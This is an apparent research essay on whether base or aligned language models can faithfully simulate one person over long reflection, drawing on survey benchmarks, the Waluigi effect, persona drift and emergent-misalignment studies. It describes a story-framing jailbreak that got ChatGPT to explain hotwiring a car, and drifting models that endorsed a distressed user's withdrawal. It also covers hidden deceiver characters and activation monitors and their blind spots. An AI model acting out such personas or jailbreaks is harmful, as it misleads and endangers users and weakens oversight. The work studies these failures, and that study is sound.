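The base models do better on Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far a wrong answer is from the right one when the options have an order. For example, one question asks about a household's finances, with answers ranging from living comfortably to being unable to meet basic expenses. A simulated respondent who picks the answer next to the right one adds less to the error than one who picks the opposite end. The base models beat the uniform guess on this measure in 20 of 21 comparisons, so their wrong answers were often close to the right ones.

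The study also measured how far apart the six groups were. The base models got the pattern of differences roughly right, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 against the human data, but shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. The aligned models had lower correlations, 0.35 to 0.59, and roughly doubled the differences. If something similar happened with individuals, a base model would make Ana too much like everyone else, and an aligned model would turn her into a caricature of a nurse. But the models in this study were given only a one-line label, and thirty years of letters might reduce both errors.

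The aligned models' replies were also very repetitive. In their two-word phrases, they were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies were, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues had turned up the setting that makes a model's word choice more random.

The aligned models were better at estimation in two of the three pairs, and the 7B pair was close to a tie. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which took only this part of the test, had the lowest error of any model, 0.142. The aligned 32B model had an error of 0.185 when it stated percentages, lower than that of any base model writing as respondents. An aligned model's forecast is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to know what people like Ana tend to think. This supports the variant in which an aligned model predicts Ana's conclusions in its own voice, although a list of percentages gives her no reasons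 to consider.

In the emulation test, the base models received an interview as their prompt and the aligned models received an instruction. This was sensible, since each kind of model got the format it was built for, but the study does not show how the aligned models would have done with the interview. The results might also differ on topics where opinion is less partisan than it is on economics.

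The answers also date from 2019, while the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, so Grief-Albert and colleagues can't tell whether a model portrays the opinions of a particular year or a blend of several. A model given a letter that Ana wrote in the 1990s might similarly interpret some of her older opinions in light of later ones.

### Why a larger benchmark puts aligned models first

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets and seem at first to have found the opposite. Their datasets cover people in more than 130 countries and include moral dilemmas, gambling choices and personality tests as well as opinion surveys. They convert total variation distance into a score:

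S = 100 × (1 − error of the model ÷ error of a uniform guess).

A perfect match scores 100, a model no better than the guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In practice, the denominator is the guess's average error over a whole dataset, because the guess has no error on a question that splits people exactly evenly, which would leave the fraction undefined.

The sixteen highest-scoring models were all aligned models. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, while the best base model, the 32B version of OLMo 2, scored 15.90. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

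The gap between 40.80 and 15.90 doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because Claude and OLMo differ in many other ways. Comparing a base model with a later-trained version of the same model is more informative. Later training raised the score of Qwen2.5-72B from 13.34 to 27.61 and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 1.21 to 16.56, but it often lowered the scores of smaller models. The 7B version of OLMo 2, for example, scored 2.56 as a base model and −21.36 after the full course of later training.

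Much of the disagreement with Grief-Albert and colleagues comes from how the two teams obtained their answers. Hu and colleagues gave base models a multiple-choice question and read off the probability of each answer's letter as the next token. They asked aligned models to state what percentage of the group would choose each option. In the terms used above, the aligned models were estimating, while the base models were much closer to emulating.

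Hu and colleagues chose the method that suited each kind of model, and checked that choice by also reading the aligned models by token probabilities. Every aligned model they tried this way did much worse, and many scored far below zero. Grief-Albert and colleagues also used token probabilities, on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, and base models did better at every size. They put little weight on this result because models tend to favour an option for its position in the list, and because their 14B base model did little better than a uniform guess.

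The two studies are compatible. Aligned models seem to have learned a good deal about what various groups believe, and they can report it when asked, but much of it is missing when they speak as a member of the group. When ranking survey simulators, it is fair to let each model use its best method, but the emulation results matter more for choosing which model should speak as Ana.

### Questions on which people agree and questions on which they don't

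Hu and colleagues found that, across 13 pairs of models, the gain from later training fell almost linearly as disagreement among people rose (r = −0.942). They measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly. The gain was as much as 40 points on questions with near-consensus and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. On the most divisive questions, the aligned models did worse than the base models they came from.

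Their explanation is that the two kinds of training penalize different mistakes. Pre-training in effect minimizes

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is how often people write something and q is the probability the model gives it. The penalty becomes very large when people often write something that the model treats as nearly impossible, so the model learns to leave room for everything people say. Reinforcement learning, a common part of safety training, in effect minimizes D(q‖σ), where σ is a target that favours highly rated answers. Here the model pays heavily for producing what the target rules out, but it pays little for ignoring some of the answers that the target allows. It can settle on one good answer and forget the others.

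They also estimated that later training added 6.46 points by making models better at following instructions and reasoning about the described person, and took away 1.74 by making their answers less varied, for a net gain of 4.72 points. The labels for the two effects are partly guesswork, since the analysis measures the change in variety and attributes everything else to the first effect.

The base models' probabilities were flatter on average, which may also explain some of their advantage on divisive questions. When the public is split almost evenly, a uniform guess is nearly right, so a model with fairly flat probabilities will score well even without understanding people. A test on divisive questions therefore slightly overstates how well the base models portray people.

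Variety means something different in a simulation of one person. Ana described treating every patient on her ward alike, and if she is settled on that, a faithful simulation should say so nearly every time. An aligned model's narrow range of answers would do no harm there, as long as it matched hers. The question about kin and strangers is harder because her letter and her interview support different answers. A base model might produce both answers across repeated attempts, while an aligned model might produce only one. This is only an analogy, since Hu and colleagues measured disagreement between people, not ambivalence within one person.

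The benchmark has two more discouraging results for anyone who wants moral advice. The leading models were much better at reproducing stated opinions than choices, including choices in moral dilemmas. They also often did worse than a uniform guess at predicting Machiavellian attitudes, belief in conspiracies and how funny people found various jokes. Hu and colleagues link these failures to research suggesting that safety training inhibits models from portraying unusual or disreputable views. The leading models were all aligned, so the results don't prove that safety training caused the failures. If it did, an aligned model would be least faithful to the parts of Ana that an assistant isn't supposed to have, such as a grudge or a cruel sense of humour.

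Another kind of training might avoid some of this. Centaur is a version of Llama that researchers trained further on records of psychology experiments, without turning it into an assistant. It scored 8.54, against 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for the assistant version, and it kept the base model's strength on divisive questions. Someone could train a base model on Ana's letters instead of placing them in its context, though one person's letters would provide much less training data than Centaur had.

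### An assistant's preferences in someone else's words

In all these comparisons, the researchers gave the two kinds of model different prompts or read their answers differently. Marks and colleagues ran a small experiment that avoids both problems. They wrote the start of a message from a human user asking the assistant to do one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. For heads, the assistant must work out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and for tails, it must write a program that calculates how to release toxic chemicals into a city's water supply to do the most harm. The message stops just before the result of the flip, and the model has to continue it.

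Earlier tests had placed the dice problem among Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks and the poisoning program among its least preferred. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues repeated this with 50 versions, combining five preferred tasks with five that the model tends to avoid and swapping which one went with heads. The bias towards the preferred task held across these versions. The base model from which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was made usually gave each side a probability of about 50%.

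The speaker in this text is a human, and how a coin lands doesn't depend on what the assistant would like to do, yet the assistant's preferences still changed what happened. This is evidence that safety training can affect text in another person's voice, including reports of events as well as opinions. A simulated Ana who recalled the loan to her brother might say that he paid it back, which the letters don't mention, because the model tends to produce stories in which generosity works out well.

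Marks and colleagues offer three possible explanations, and each would affect Ana differently. The underlying model may have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's, which could influence anything it writes. It may have learned to predict that situations turn out as the Assistant would like, so Ana's character could be accurate while the events around her were too convenient. Or the Assistant's traits may carry over to every character the model writes, which would make Ana herself slightly inaccurate. None of these explanations requires the Assistant to be playing Ana, which is what the idea of second-order simulation supposes.

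The experiment was very different from asking for moral advice. It tested a single model on two tasks from opposite extremes, one harmless and the other a request to help poison a city. Developers train models hard to refuse the second kind of request. A mild trained preference, such as one for balanced views about family duty, may have much less effect on how a model portrays people, or none.

Marks and colleagues also report that aligned models usually write much as base models do outside the format of a conversation with an assistant. This should encourage people who only have access to an aligned model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that show a user is speaking, it treated the sentence as part of a computer file and completed the file instead of writing a poem.

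Ana's family could try the same thing by giving an aligned model her letters as a plain document that breaks off at the start of a new letter, with no instruction to play anyone. This might recover much of the base models' advantage, since the aligned models in the survey study were all following instructions. The coin flip suggests it wouldn't recover all of it, and nobody seems to have measured how much it would.

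### From groups to one person

Surveys of groups are weak evidence of how faithfully a model would portray Ana. A model could match the overall spread of opinion among nurses perfectly while giving each nurse another nurse's opinions.

Kang's work comes closer to what Ana needs in some respects, because it includes conversation and longer descriptions of people. Across seven families of models and five collections of dialogues, base models assigned higher probability than aligned models did to what human users wrote next. They also kept more of the variety in people's language and better reproduced how users move between asking, answering and changing the subject. However, models score higher on these measures when they match a person's wording. An aligned model that understood Ana's view of family duty but expressed it in phrases she would never use would score lower than a base model that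 had her style and the wrong view.

The life stories that Kang places before survey questions also improved the results. The method estimates the age, income and other traits of each story's imaginary author, then pairs each real respondent with a story by multiplying the probabilities that the traits match:

w = P(same age group) × P(same income group) × …

A high w means the story's author is a good stand-in for the respondent. Base models matched Pew survey results more closely with these stories in their context than with existing ways of describing a persona. Their answers were also more consistent with each other, and the improvement held for groups that surveys tend to under-represent.

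Longer and more coherent stories did better still, allowing base models to reproduce how American partisans misjudge one another, for instance by exaggerating how much the other side dislikes them. This is a good sign for a record as long as Ana's, because it suggests that models use the detail. But each story describes a stand-in of similar age and background to a respondent, not the respondent. Kang checks whether the answers are right for the group as a whole, so a stand-in can disagree with its human counterpart about everything as long as another stand-in offsets the error.

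*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict individual people, using a South Korean survey about COVID-19 from May 2020. The 1,466 respondents rated the accuracy of 36 claims, half of them false. Each person's discernment was the average rating they gave the true claims minus the average they gave the false ones. The researchers set aside 74 people as examples and tried to predict the other 1,392 from their age, politics, education, thinking style and exposure to information.

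The best method reached a correlation of 0.37 between real and predicted discernment, which accounts for about 14% of the differences between people. It involved training an 8B model on the 74 examples and adding a component that chose among the possible ratings. Prompting alone gave correlations from 0.12, when the model predicted all 36 ratings at once from the profile, to 0.31, when it took the claims one at a time.

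One of the prompting methods shows that a model can reproduce a group's overall spread while matching its individual members poorly. When the model saw five example respondents and then rated all 36 claims at once, its simulated Koreans had the second most realistic spread of discernment of the six methods, but their discernment correlated at only 0.18 with that of the real individuals they represented.

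These profiles were thin compared with a box of letters. Choi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave models the transcripts of two-hour interviews with Americans. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own earlier answers when asked again. If a person repeats 80% of her answers, the simulation would match about 68% of them. Ana's record includes a long interview, so this may be the most relevant result for her, and it is much more hopeful than a correlation of 0.37.

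None of this shows whether a base model or an aligned one would better predict an individual. Choi and colleagues compared prompting with training and didn't include matched pairs of base and aligned models. A better test for Ana would give both models in a pair most of her letters, hold back the rest, and see which predicted them more accurately. It would have to score the opinions separately from the wording. The family could run a version of this test by removing the letter about the loan and asking each model what she did with the money and why.

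Passing would show only that a model could portray Ana as she was. The scheme needs her views after long reflection, and there are reasons to doubt that skill at predicting survey answers carries over. Hu and colleagues used only single questions with fixed answers, and Grief-Albert and colleagues leave longer dialogue to later work. Letting models reason before predicting made almost no difference in Hu and colleagues' tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46, and OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 with more reasoning effort.

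They suspect that step-by-step reasoning makes models portray people as more rational than they are, since most people answer surveys quickly. That might be an advantage in simulating an idealized Ana, who is supposed to have thought carefully, so accuracy about quick answers may be the wrong measure.

### Which base models anyone can use

Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that developers of the most capable models don't release the base versions. Marks and colleagues could run the coin flip on the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they work at Anthropic. Ana's family would have to use an openly available base model such as Qwen3-14B or Olmo 3 and compare it with aligned models that are far more capable.

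It is unclear how much this disadvantages them. Hu and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with model size, for both base and aligned models. Across eight models, scores also correlated strongly with results on a test of knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94). But in the survey study, the smallest base model was the best at emulation. Olmo 3's emulation error rose from 0.248 in the 7B version to 0.274 in the 32B version, although the larger version was better at estimation. With so few models this could be chance, but a small base model may be good enough for short answers in an ordinary person's voice.

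Reflection is more demanding, because a simulated Ana who is asked about votes for digital minds has to follow arguments about consciousness and political equality that the real Ana never wrote about, and keep track of them over many pages. A 7B model might sound just like her but fail to follow the arguments. Outside researchers also can't test whether base models as capable as the best commercial models would keep their advantage, so this remains unknown.

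## Whether a simulated person turns into another character

Survey answers are short, but the scheme needs a model that can keep simulating Ana for hundreds of exchanges, each made up of a prompt and her reply. The model predicts each reply partly from Ana's earlier ones, so one odd passage can change which character it is most likely to simulate.

### How one line can change the speaker

The model's prediction behaves like a weighted average over the characters who could have written the text so far:

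P(next | text) = w₁P₁(next | text) + w₂P₂(next | text) + …

Here Pᵢ is the probability that character i would write a given passage next, and wᵢ is that character's current weight. This is Kang's average over possible writers, with a list of separate characters in place of a continuous range. When a new passage x appears, the weights change:

new wᵢ = wᵢPᵢ(x) ÷ [w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …].

Characters who would probably have written x gain weight, and characters who would not have written it lose weight.

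Suppose only two characters fit Ana's letters: Ana as she really was, with a weight of 99%, and a deceiver posing as her, with a weight of 1%. The simulated Ana then tells the real one that mentioning these conversations to her brother would be a betrayal. If a deceiver is 50 times as likely as Ana to write that line, the odds on the deceiver rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a weight of about 34%. A second line of the same kind raises the odds to 2,500:99, or about 96%. Nearly everything after that comes from the deceiver, who still has Ana's style and memories.

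Manipulative lines may be rare at first. If the real Ana would write one in 0.1% of exchanges and the deceiver in 5%, the mixture starts by producing one in about 0.15% of exchanges. After the first, the rate rises to about 1.7%, nearly twelve times as high. Ordinary lines shift the weights back only slightly, because the deceiver also writes them 95% of the time. It would take about 78 ordinary exchanges in a row to cancel the effect of one manipulative line.

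### The Waluigi effect

Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, argues that a simulated character can easily turn into another one but does not easily turn back. The effect is named after Waluigi, the spiteful double of Nintendo's Luigi. Nardo claims that training or prompting a model to have a good property makes it easier to get the model to show the opposite property.

Nardo's example is a chatbot called Bob, whose prompt has him agree that croissants are terrible and that only an English breakfast is acceptable. Someone who read this on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants and will join a rebellion by the last chapter. A model trained on many such novels should also assign that outcome some probability. Rules also tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them. A forum that bans discussion of pink elephants, for example,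 has probably had users who discussed them.

Nardo also argues that once a character has been described, specifying the opposite character takes very little more information. Describing an honest, warm, politically moderate nurse takes a good deal of information, but reversing those traits then describes her opposite. Stories use this when they give a heroine an antagonist who is her mirror image.

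If Nardo is right, stating above Ana's letters that she never manipulates anyone would make a manipulative Ana slightly more likely. Nardo also expects a character described as perfectly honest, with an IQ of 9,000, to make more silly mistakes than one described modestly, because extravagant descriptions mostly come from bad fiction. Introducing the simulated Ana as a perfectly wise version of herself might therefore do more harm than good. The letters alone are probably safer, because people seldom list their own virtues when they write to a brother.

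A simulated person's turn into a deceiver is said to be hard to reverse because a deceiver can write anything an honest person would, so no later line can rule the deceiver out. But a single line can nearly rule out an honest person if she would be very unlikely to write it. Nardo conjectured that the bad characters are "attractor states", and that any conversation that lasts long enough will end in one.

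Nardo's main evidence was the Bing chatbot of early 2023. In the conversations that users posted, it often went from polite to hostile and never, according to Nardo, from hostile back to polite. This evidence is weak because people post their most alarming conversations and all of these came from one product. In the comments on Nardo's essay, one reader suggested that Bing's developers had simply trained it badly. Another pointed out that fiction also has gruff characters who turn out to be kind, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*. Nardo replied that such double agents are rarer and are still practised liars.

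Nardo's method of turning a chatbot into another character is to write it into a story about a rebellion. In one reader's trial, ChatGPT played a freed prisoner and explained how to hotwire a car. But when another character later in the story asked for something else that OpenAI forbids, ChatGPT refused and spoke as a language model again.

Nardo also doubts that safety training removes the deceivers, because a character who behaves well whenever someone is rating it gets the same ratings as an honest one. A reader replied that training also gives a deceiver who never shows itself no advantage over the honest characters. So the argument might explain why some deceivers remain after safety training, but not why their number would increase.

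### The reply from calibration

The best objection to Nardo's conjecture is that an event with some chance of happening at every step may still never happen, if the chance shrinks quickly enough. A reader of the essay gave a toy example in which Luigi always writes the letter A, Waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of 50%. Every A doubles the odds on Luigi, so a B becomes less likely each time. As the text gets longer, the probability that a B has appeared approaches 50%, which is Waluigi's starting weight.

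The same holds for any mixture, on two assumptions. The model must be calibrated, which here means that it writes each passage exactly as often as the mixture says. And the characters must be fixed, so that each one follows the same habits from beginning to end. Call the deceiver's weight w, its probability of writing passage x P_D(x), and the mixture's probability P(x). If x appears, the deceiver's weight becomes wP_D(x)/P(x). Since x appears with probability P(x), the expected new weight is

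Σₓ P(x) × wP_D(x)/P(x) = w Σₓ P_D(x) = w.

P(x) cancels and the deceiver's probabilities add up to 1, so the deceiver's weight stays the same on average. In Ana's case, a manipulative line has a 0.149% chance of appearing and raises the deceiver's weight to 33.6%. In the other 99.851% of cases, the weight falls to 0.951%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 1%, the deceiver's original weight.

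Sampling from such a mixture gives the same results as picking one character at random, in proportion to its weight, before the first word and having that character write everything. The deceiver therefore writes 1% of the simulations, whether they run to ten exchanges or ten thousand. A longer text gives the deceiver more chances to show itself, but doesn't make it more likely that the character is a deceiver. The deceiver's weight can reach 50% in at most 2% of simulations, because otherwise its average weight across simulations would exceed 1%.

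Nardo accepted that the reader might be right about the mathematics and restated the claim. An honest character's weight grows slowly and can fall again, whereas a bad character's can jump to nearly 100% in a single word and stay there. This fits the calculation if the jumps are rare enough. The deceiver's starting weight would then matter most for Ana, and a long, consistent set of letters should make it small.

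### Where the reply stops holding

The first assumption to fail is that characters are fixed. Many novels follow a decent person who becomes corrupt halfway through, and their early chapters may look just like those of a novel whose hero stays decent, so nothing in them counts against a later fall. Suppose the model gives a weight of 10% to stories in which Ana becomes manipulative. As the calculation says, that weight needn't rise on average. But Ana would be manipulative in hardly any simulations on the first page and in about one in ten by the end. The model would then be wrong about Ana, even though it would be perfectly calibrated about how often characters in such stories become corrupt.

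Marks and colleagues describe this possibility for AI assistants. A model may simulate a whole story in which the assistant is only one character. The story may resemble *Breaking Bad*, whose hero begins as a mild chemistry teacher and ends as a drug lord, or *The Manchurian Candidate*, in which a man is a sleeper agent without knowing it. In either case, the plot, or an implied author behind it, leads the character into corruption that the character didn't plan or intend.

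This makes one natural safeguard much less useful. Ana's family might stop the simulation every fifty exchanges and ask her whether she means to deceive anyone. An Ana who already meant to might give herself away, but one who becomes corrupt only later in the story would truthfully say no. How likely such a story is depends on what kind of document the model treats the reflection as.

Calibration can also fail because base models learn from text that other people wrote, but in a long simulation they read mostly their own output, including their mistakes. Suppose the model produced manipulative lines twice as often as its own mixture implied. Each line would still count as evidence for the deceiver, and the deceiver's expected weight would rise from 1% to about 1.05% in a single exchange. Similar errors could build up over hundreds of exchanges. Errors in the other direction would lower the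 deceiver's expected weight. Users can also break calibration without noticing if they change the setting that controls how random the model's word choice is, because after any change the output no longer follows the mixture.

The calculation covers only text the model samples itself, but in the scheme other people supply facts, arguments and questions. If someone keeps asking Ana what she would do if nobody could stop her, the questions may shift the model toward a character who has an answer ready. Because the model didn't choose those questions, their effects may not average out.

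Finally, a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. Readers of Nardo's essay used this limit to defend part of the original claim. In the toy example, suppose the context window holds only the last ten letters, and that Waluigi writes only Bs after his first B. Ten As in a row bring his weight down to 1/1,025, but more As can't lower it further, because each new one pushes an old one out of the window. The chance of a B therefore stays at about 1 in 2,050 for every letter, and sooner or later one appears. From then on the window always contains a B, so Luigi can't return.

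Thousands of pages of reflection could exceed the context window of an openly available base model, and are much longer than most of the documents in its training text. The family could keep the letters permanently in the context window and let only the oldest reflections drop out. This would preserve the strongest evidence about who Ana is, but the model would still lose some of the record of how she had behaved since. Nardo later withdrew the claim that a turn to a bad character is inevitable, and mentioned that a long text can also get stuck repeating the same word forever, which a reader would at least notice.

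### A small risk over many exchanges

If a simulated person has a chance h of lastingly turning into another character in each exchange, the share of simulations intact after n exchanges is (1 − h)ⁿ. If h is 0.5%, half have turned after about 138 exchanges, and only about 8% are intact after 500. To keep 90% intact for 500 exchanges, h would have to be about 0.02%, or one turn in roughly 4,700 exchanges. Nobody could establish a rate that low by reading a few dozen sample conversations.

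These figures assume that the risk never falls. In a calibrated mixture of fixed characters, it falls with length because the deceiver was never speaking in a growing share of the surviving simulations. The risk is constant in the toy model with a short memory, and it rises in a plot that is building towards a betrayal. The disagreement between Nardo and the critics therefore depends on how h changes with length, which someone could measure.

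Whether turns last matters just as much. If a simulation that had turned had a 5% chance of turning back in each exchange, only about 9% of simulations would be in the turned state at any moment in the long run, compared with nearly all of them if no turn ever reversed. However, the manipulative pages would remain after Ana turned back, and she might keep reasoning from their conclusions.

### Which conversations cause drift

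The most detailed measurements come from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which found a direction in models' internal activity for how assistant-like the current character is. The study used three models with safety training, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. To find the direction, the researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different instructions per role. They then subtracted the average activity across the roles from the average when the model answered without an assigned role.

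The experiment measured drift in conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI system playing the user. It covered four areas, with 100 conversations in each, and was repeated with three different systems as the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. This happened in all three models, whichever system played the user.

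Ana's two questions are close to the two areas that caused the most drift. The question about kin leads to her brother and the money, which she may find painful. The question about digital minds might easily lead her to ask whether she is one herself. The messages that moved the model furthest included emotional confessions, messages pressing it to reflect on its own workings or describe its experience, and requests to write in a particular voice, which is what the whole scheme has the model do.

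Lu and colleagues also found that the content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell along the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The models' positions seem to have depended mostly on what the user had just said, and much less on their previous positions. This counts against Nardo's claim that a turn into another character is hard to reverse, although the user's messages depended on how the conversation had gone.

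In one case study, the first message told Qwen to play a broker who arranges insider trading, and it gave unethical advice for several turns. Ordinary requests for explanations then moved it back towards the Assistant, and in half of the reruns it refused to help with a fake passport. At least in this model, the Assistant was itself something of an attractor.

If an aligned model played Ana, she might be more likely to turn into the Assistant than into a villain. Every time someone asked her to explain a point or set out the options, she could become a little more like a helpful professional. Nobody would be alarmed by this change, but over a long reflection it might replace her values as thoroughly as a deceiver would. A base model has no trained Assistant to return to, so its Ana would avoid this pull but also lack whatever protection it gives.

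In a further test on Qwen, the researchers set up 2,750 opening turns in various roles and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the opening was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered. A demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, although the two were about equally far from the Assistant. Distance alone therefore doesn't make a character harmful, and a faithful simulation of Ana could be far from the Assistant and still be harmless.

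In some of the conversations, the harm was severe. In one, a user played someone in distress who was withdrawing from other people. Llama drifted away from the Assistant persona and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Qwen promised another lonely user that it would be with them forever. Neither user had asked the model to play a character.

The researchers' remedy is to set a floor under the model's position on the axis. At certain layers of the network, they replace the activity h with

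h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h lies along it and τ is the floor. If the model is above the floor, nothing changes, and if it has fallen below, the correction lifts it back. In tests with prompts that used a role to extract harmful answers, this cut such answers by nearly 60% without reducing the models' scores on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the distressing conversations with the floor in place, the models gently suggested that the users seek other people's company.

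The same correction would be awkward for simulating Ana, because it keeps the model close to the Assistant. A better version would find the direction that separates Ana from other characters and set the floor along that direction. But the researchers built their axis from many thousands of sample answers, and a box of letters is small by comparison. They leave richer profiles of preferences and values to later work.

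They didn't run the long conversations with base models. They did find the same axis in base models, which suggests that the range of characters exists before safety training, but this doesn't show how quickly a base model moves from one character to another over a long text.

Fifteen turns is also very short for a reflection. The nearest evidence on assigned characters is a study by Li and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues summarize. It found that a model's portrayal of a character from its opening instructions gets noticeably worse after only a few turns, because its attention to those instructions declines. Ana's letters would also come at the start, but they would be much longer than an instruction, so the model's attention to them would be less likely to decline.

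To measure drift, researchers could extend the test that uses held-back letters, which would take fairly little compute. They would run a few hundred reflections of 500 exchanges each on a base model and check at intervals how well the simulated person still predicts those letters. The results would show whether the risk of turning into another character falls as a reflection goes on or stays constant, and whether such changes reverse.

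### The characters a simulation could turn into

A simulated person can turn into another character only if the model can simulate that character, and studies of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, suggest that models can simulate villains. Researchers have found that a model trained to write insecure computer code may also start to say that it wants to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Marks and colleagues, Wang's team used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found several that became more active in the misaligned versions.

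A feature named the "toxic persona" had the most control over the effect. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. The feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training text, so fine-tuning seems to have brought out a kind of character that the model could already write.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four openly available models. Fine-tuning on bad behaviour strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features,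 and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

In both studies, the researchers changed the model itself, by fine-tuning it or adjusting its internal activity. Ana's family would change only the text in front of it, so the results show that the model contains villains, but not that a long reflection will bring one out. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues, in *Persona Vectors* (2025), found directions in a model's internal activity for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and that examples of a trait in the text could strengthen its direction, much as fine-tuning could. A manipulative line from the simulated Ana would be such an example, since the "evil" direction was partly made up of features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

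Someone running an open model could monitor these directions while Ana reflected, and stop if activation along the manipulation direction began to rise. This check would be rough, because the directions respond to villains' speech wherever it occurs and might also activate when Ana honestly recalled a cruel relative. It would also miss any change that wasn't villainous, such as a slow loss of interest in her brother.

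### What a turned adviser could do

If the simulated Ana turns into another character, the harm depends on how far the real Ana would listen to it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

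The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. They also beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group. In the last experiment, the AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

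These were leading commercial systems, which the researchers had instructed to persuade by giving information. A small open base model would probably argue less well. But the systems in the first experiment didn't have a person's letters or speak in her own voice, and they had only one short conversation with each person. The study therefore doesn't measure the effect of a simulated self, but it gives reason to doubt that an intelligent adult will simply see through one. The systems' advantage over the human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who, like Ana with digital minds, knew less about the topic.

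Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of the advantage to the amount of information the AI systems could produce. The systems' replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received further coaching. As a precaution, the family could have the simulated Ana give her verdict only in short messages, with long pauses between them. This would take little effort, but it would leave out much of the reasoning that Ana needs to judge the verdict.

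Preventing drift wouldn't remove the danger if the real person was manipulative. Suppose the letters showed that Ana often got her way by making her brother feel guilty about the loan. A faithful simulation would also use guilt, perhaps even on the real Ana if the simulated Ana decided that she needed pushing for her own good. In the mixture, a line that plays on guilt might then be only twice as likely from a deceiver as from Ana, so it would raise the deceiver's weight from 1% to only about 2%. A test against the letters would show that the portrayal was accurate.

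## What the simulator supplies where the person's record ends

If Ana's letters don't cover a question, the model has to draw its answer from other sources. The simulated Ana could then give somebody else's opinion, even after keeping the real Ana's voice, memories and character for hundreds of pages.

A simple weighting rule shows how this works. If n of Ana's statements bear on a question, the record gets a weight of n/(n + 10) and the model's prior gets the rest:

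answer = [n/(n + 10)] × record + [10/(n + 10)] × prior.

Suppose Ana's statements point to an 80% chance that she would answer yes, while the model would predict 30% for someone it had no information about. With twenty relevant statements, the model's estimate would be 63%. With two it would be 38%, and with none it would be 30%. It would take ninety statements to reach 75%. In every case the reply would be in Ana's voice, perhaps with a mention of her brother, so its style would not show how much of the opinion was hers.

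This is an illustration, not a measured law. It treats the prior as worth ten observations, but nobody knows the right number for a language model or whether one number would suit every question.

An idealized adviser would be most useful on the questions where n is smallest. Ana has had to deal with kin and strangers and has written about both, so she already has views to consult. She has more need of advice about digital minds, where n is zero. Even on kin, she made all her statements before the long reflection. They show her starting point, but the model has to use what it learned about people in general to predict how the reflection would change her.

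The same model can also fill a gap differently each time it is run, just as it can choose a different object each time in a game of twenty questions. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, don't count this as an error, because a short list of traits "massively underspecifies" an individual and each run produces a different person who fits the list. To keep a character consistent, they recommend adding each new trait to the text before asking the next question.

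In Ana's case, that would turn a guess into part of the record. Suppose one run favours votes for digital minds, which had a 30% chance, and the simulated Ana then writes twenty statements in support. If the rule counts them like real ones, the chance of another yes rises to 77%, and a reader would mistake the guess for a settled conviction. Starting again from the letters would expose the problem, since about seven runs in ten would begin with a no. But if the prior were 97%, nearly every run would agree even though the letters had contributed nothing. The family could check for this by replacing Ana's letters with those of another nurse. If the answer stayed the same, it probably didn't depend on Ana's letters.

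### Who wrote the training text

A base model's prior reflects the people who wrote its training text, roughly in proportion to how much each of them wrote. Someone who posts online every day counts for far more than someone like Ana, who writes only to her brother. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model has no access to anything that could not have reached its training data. Most private letters never reach it, so people like Ana are probably rare in the text.

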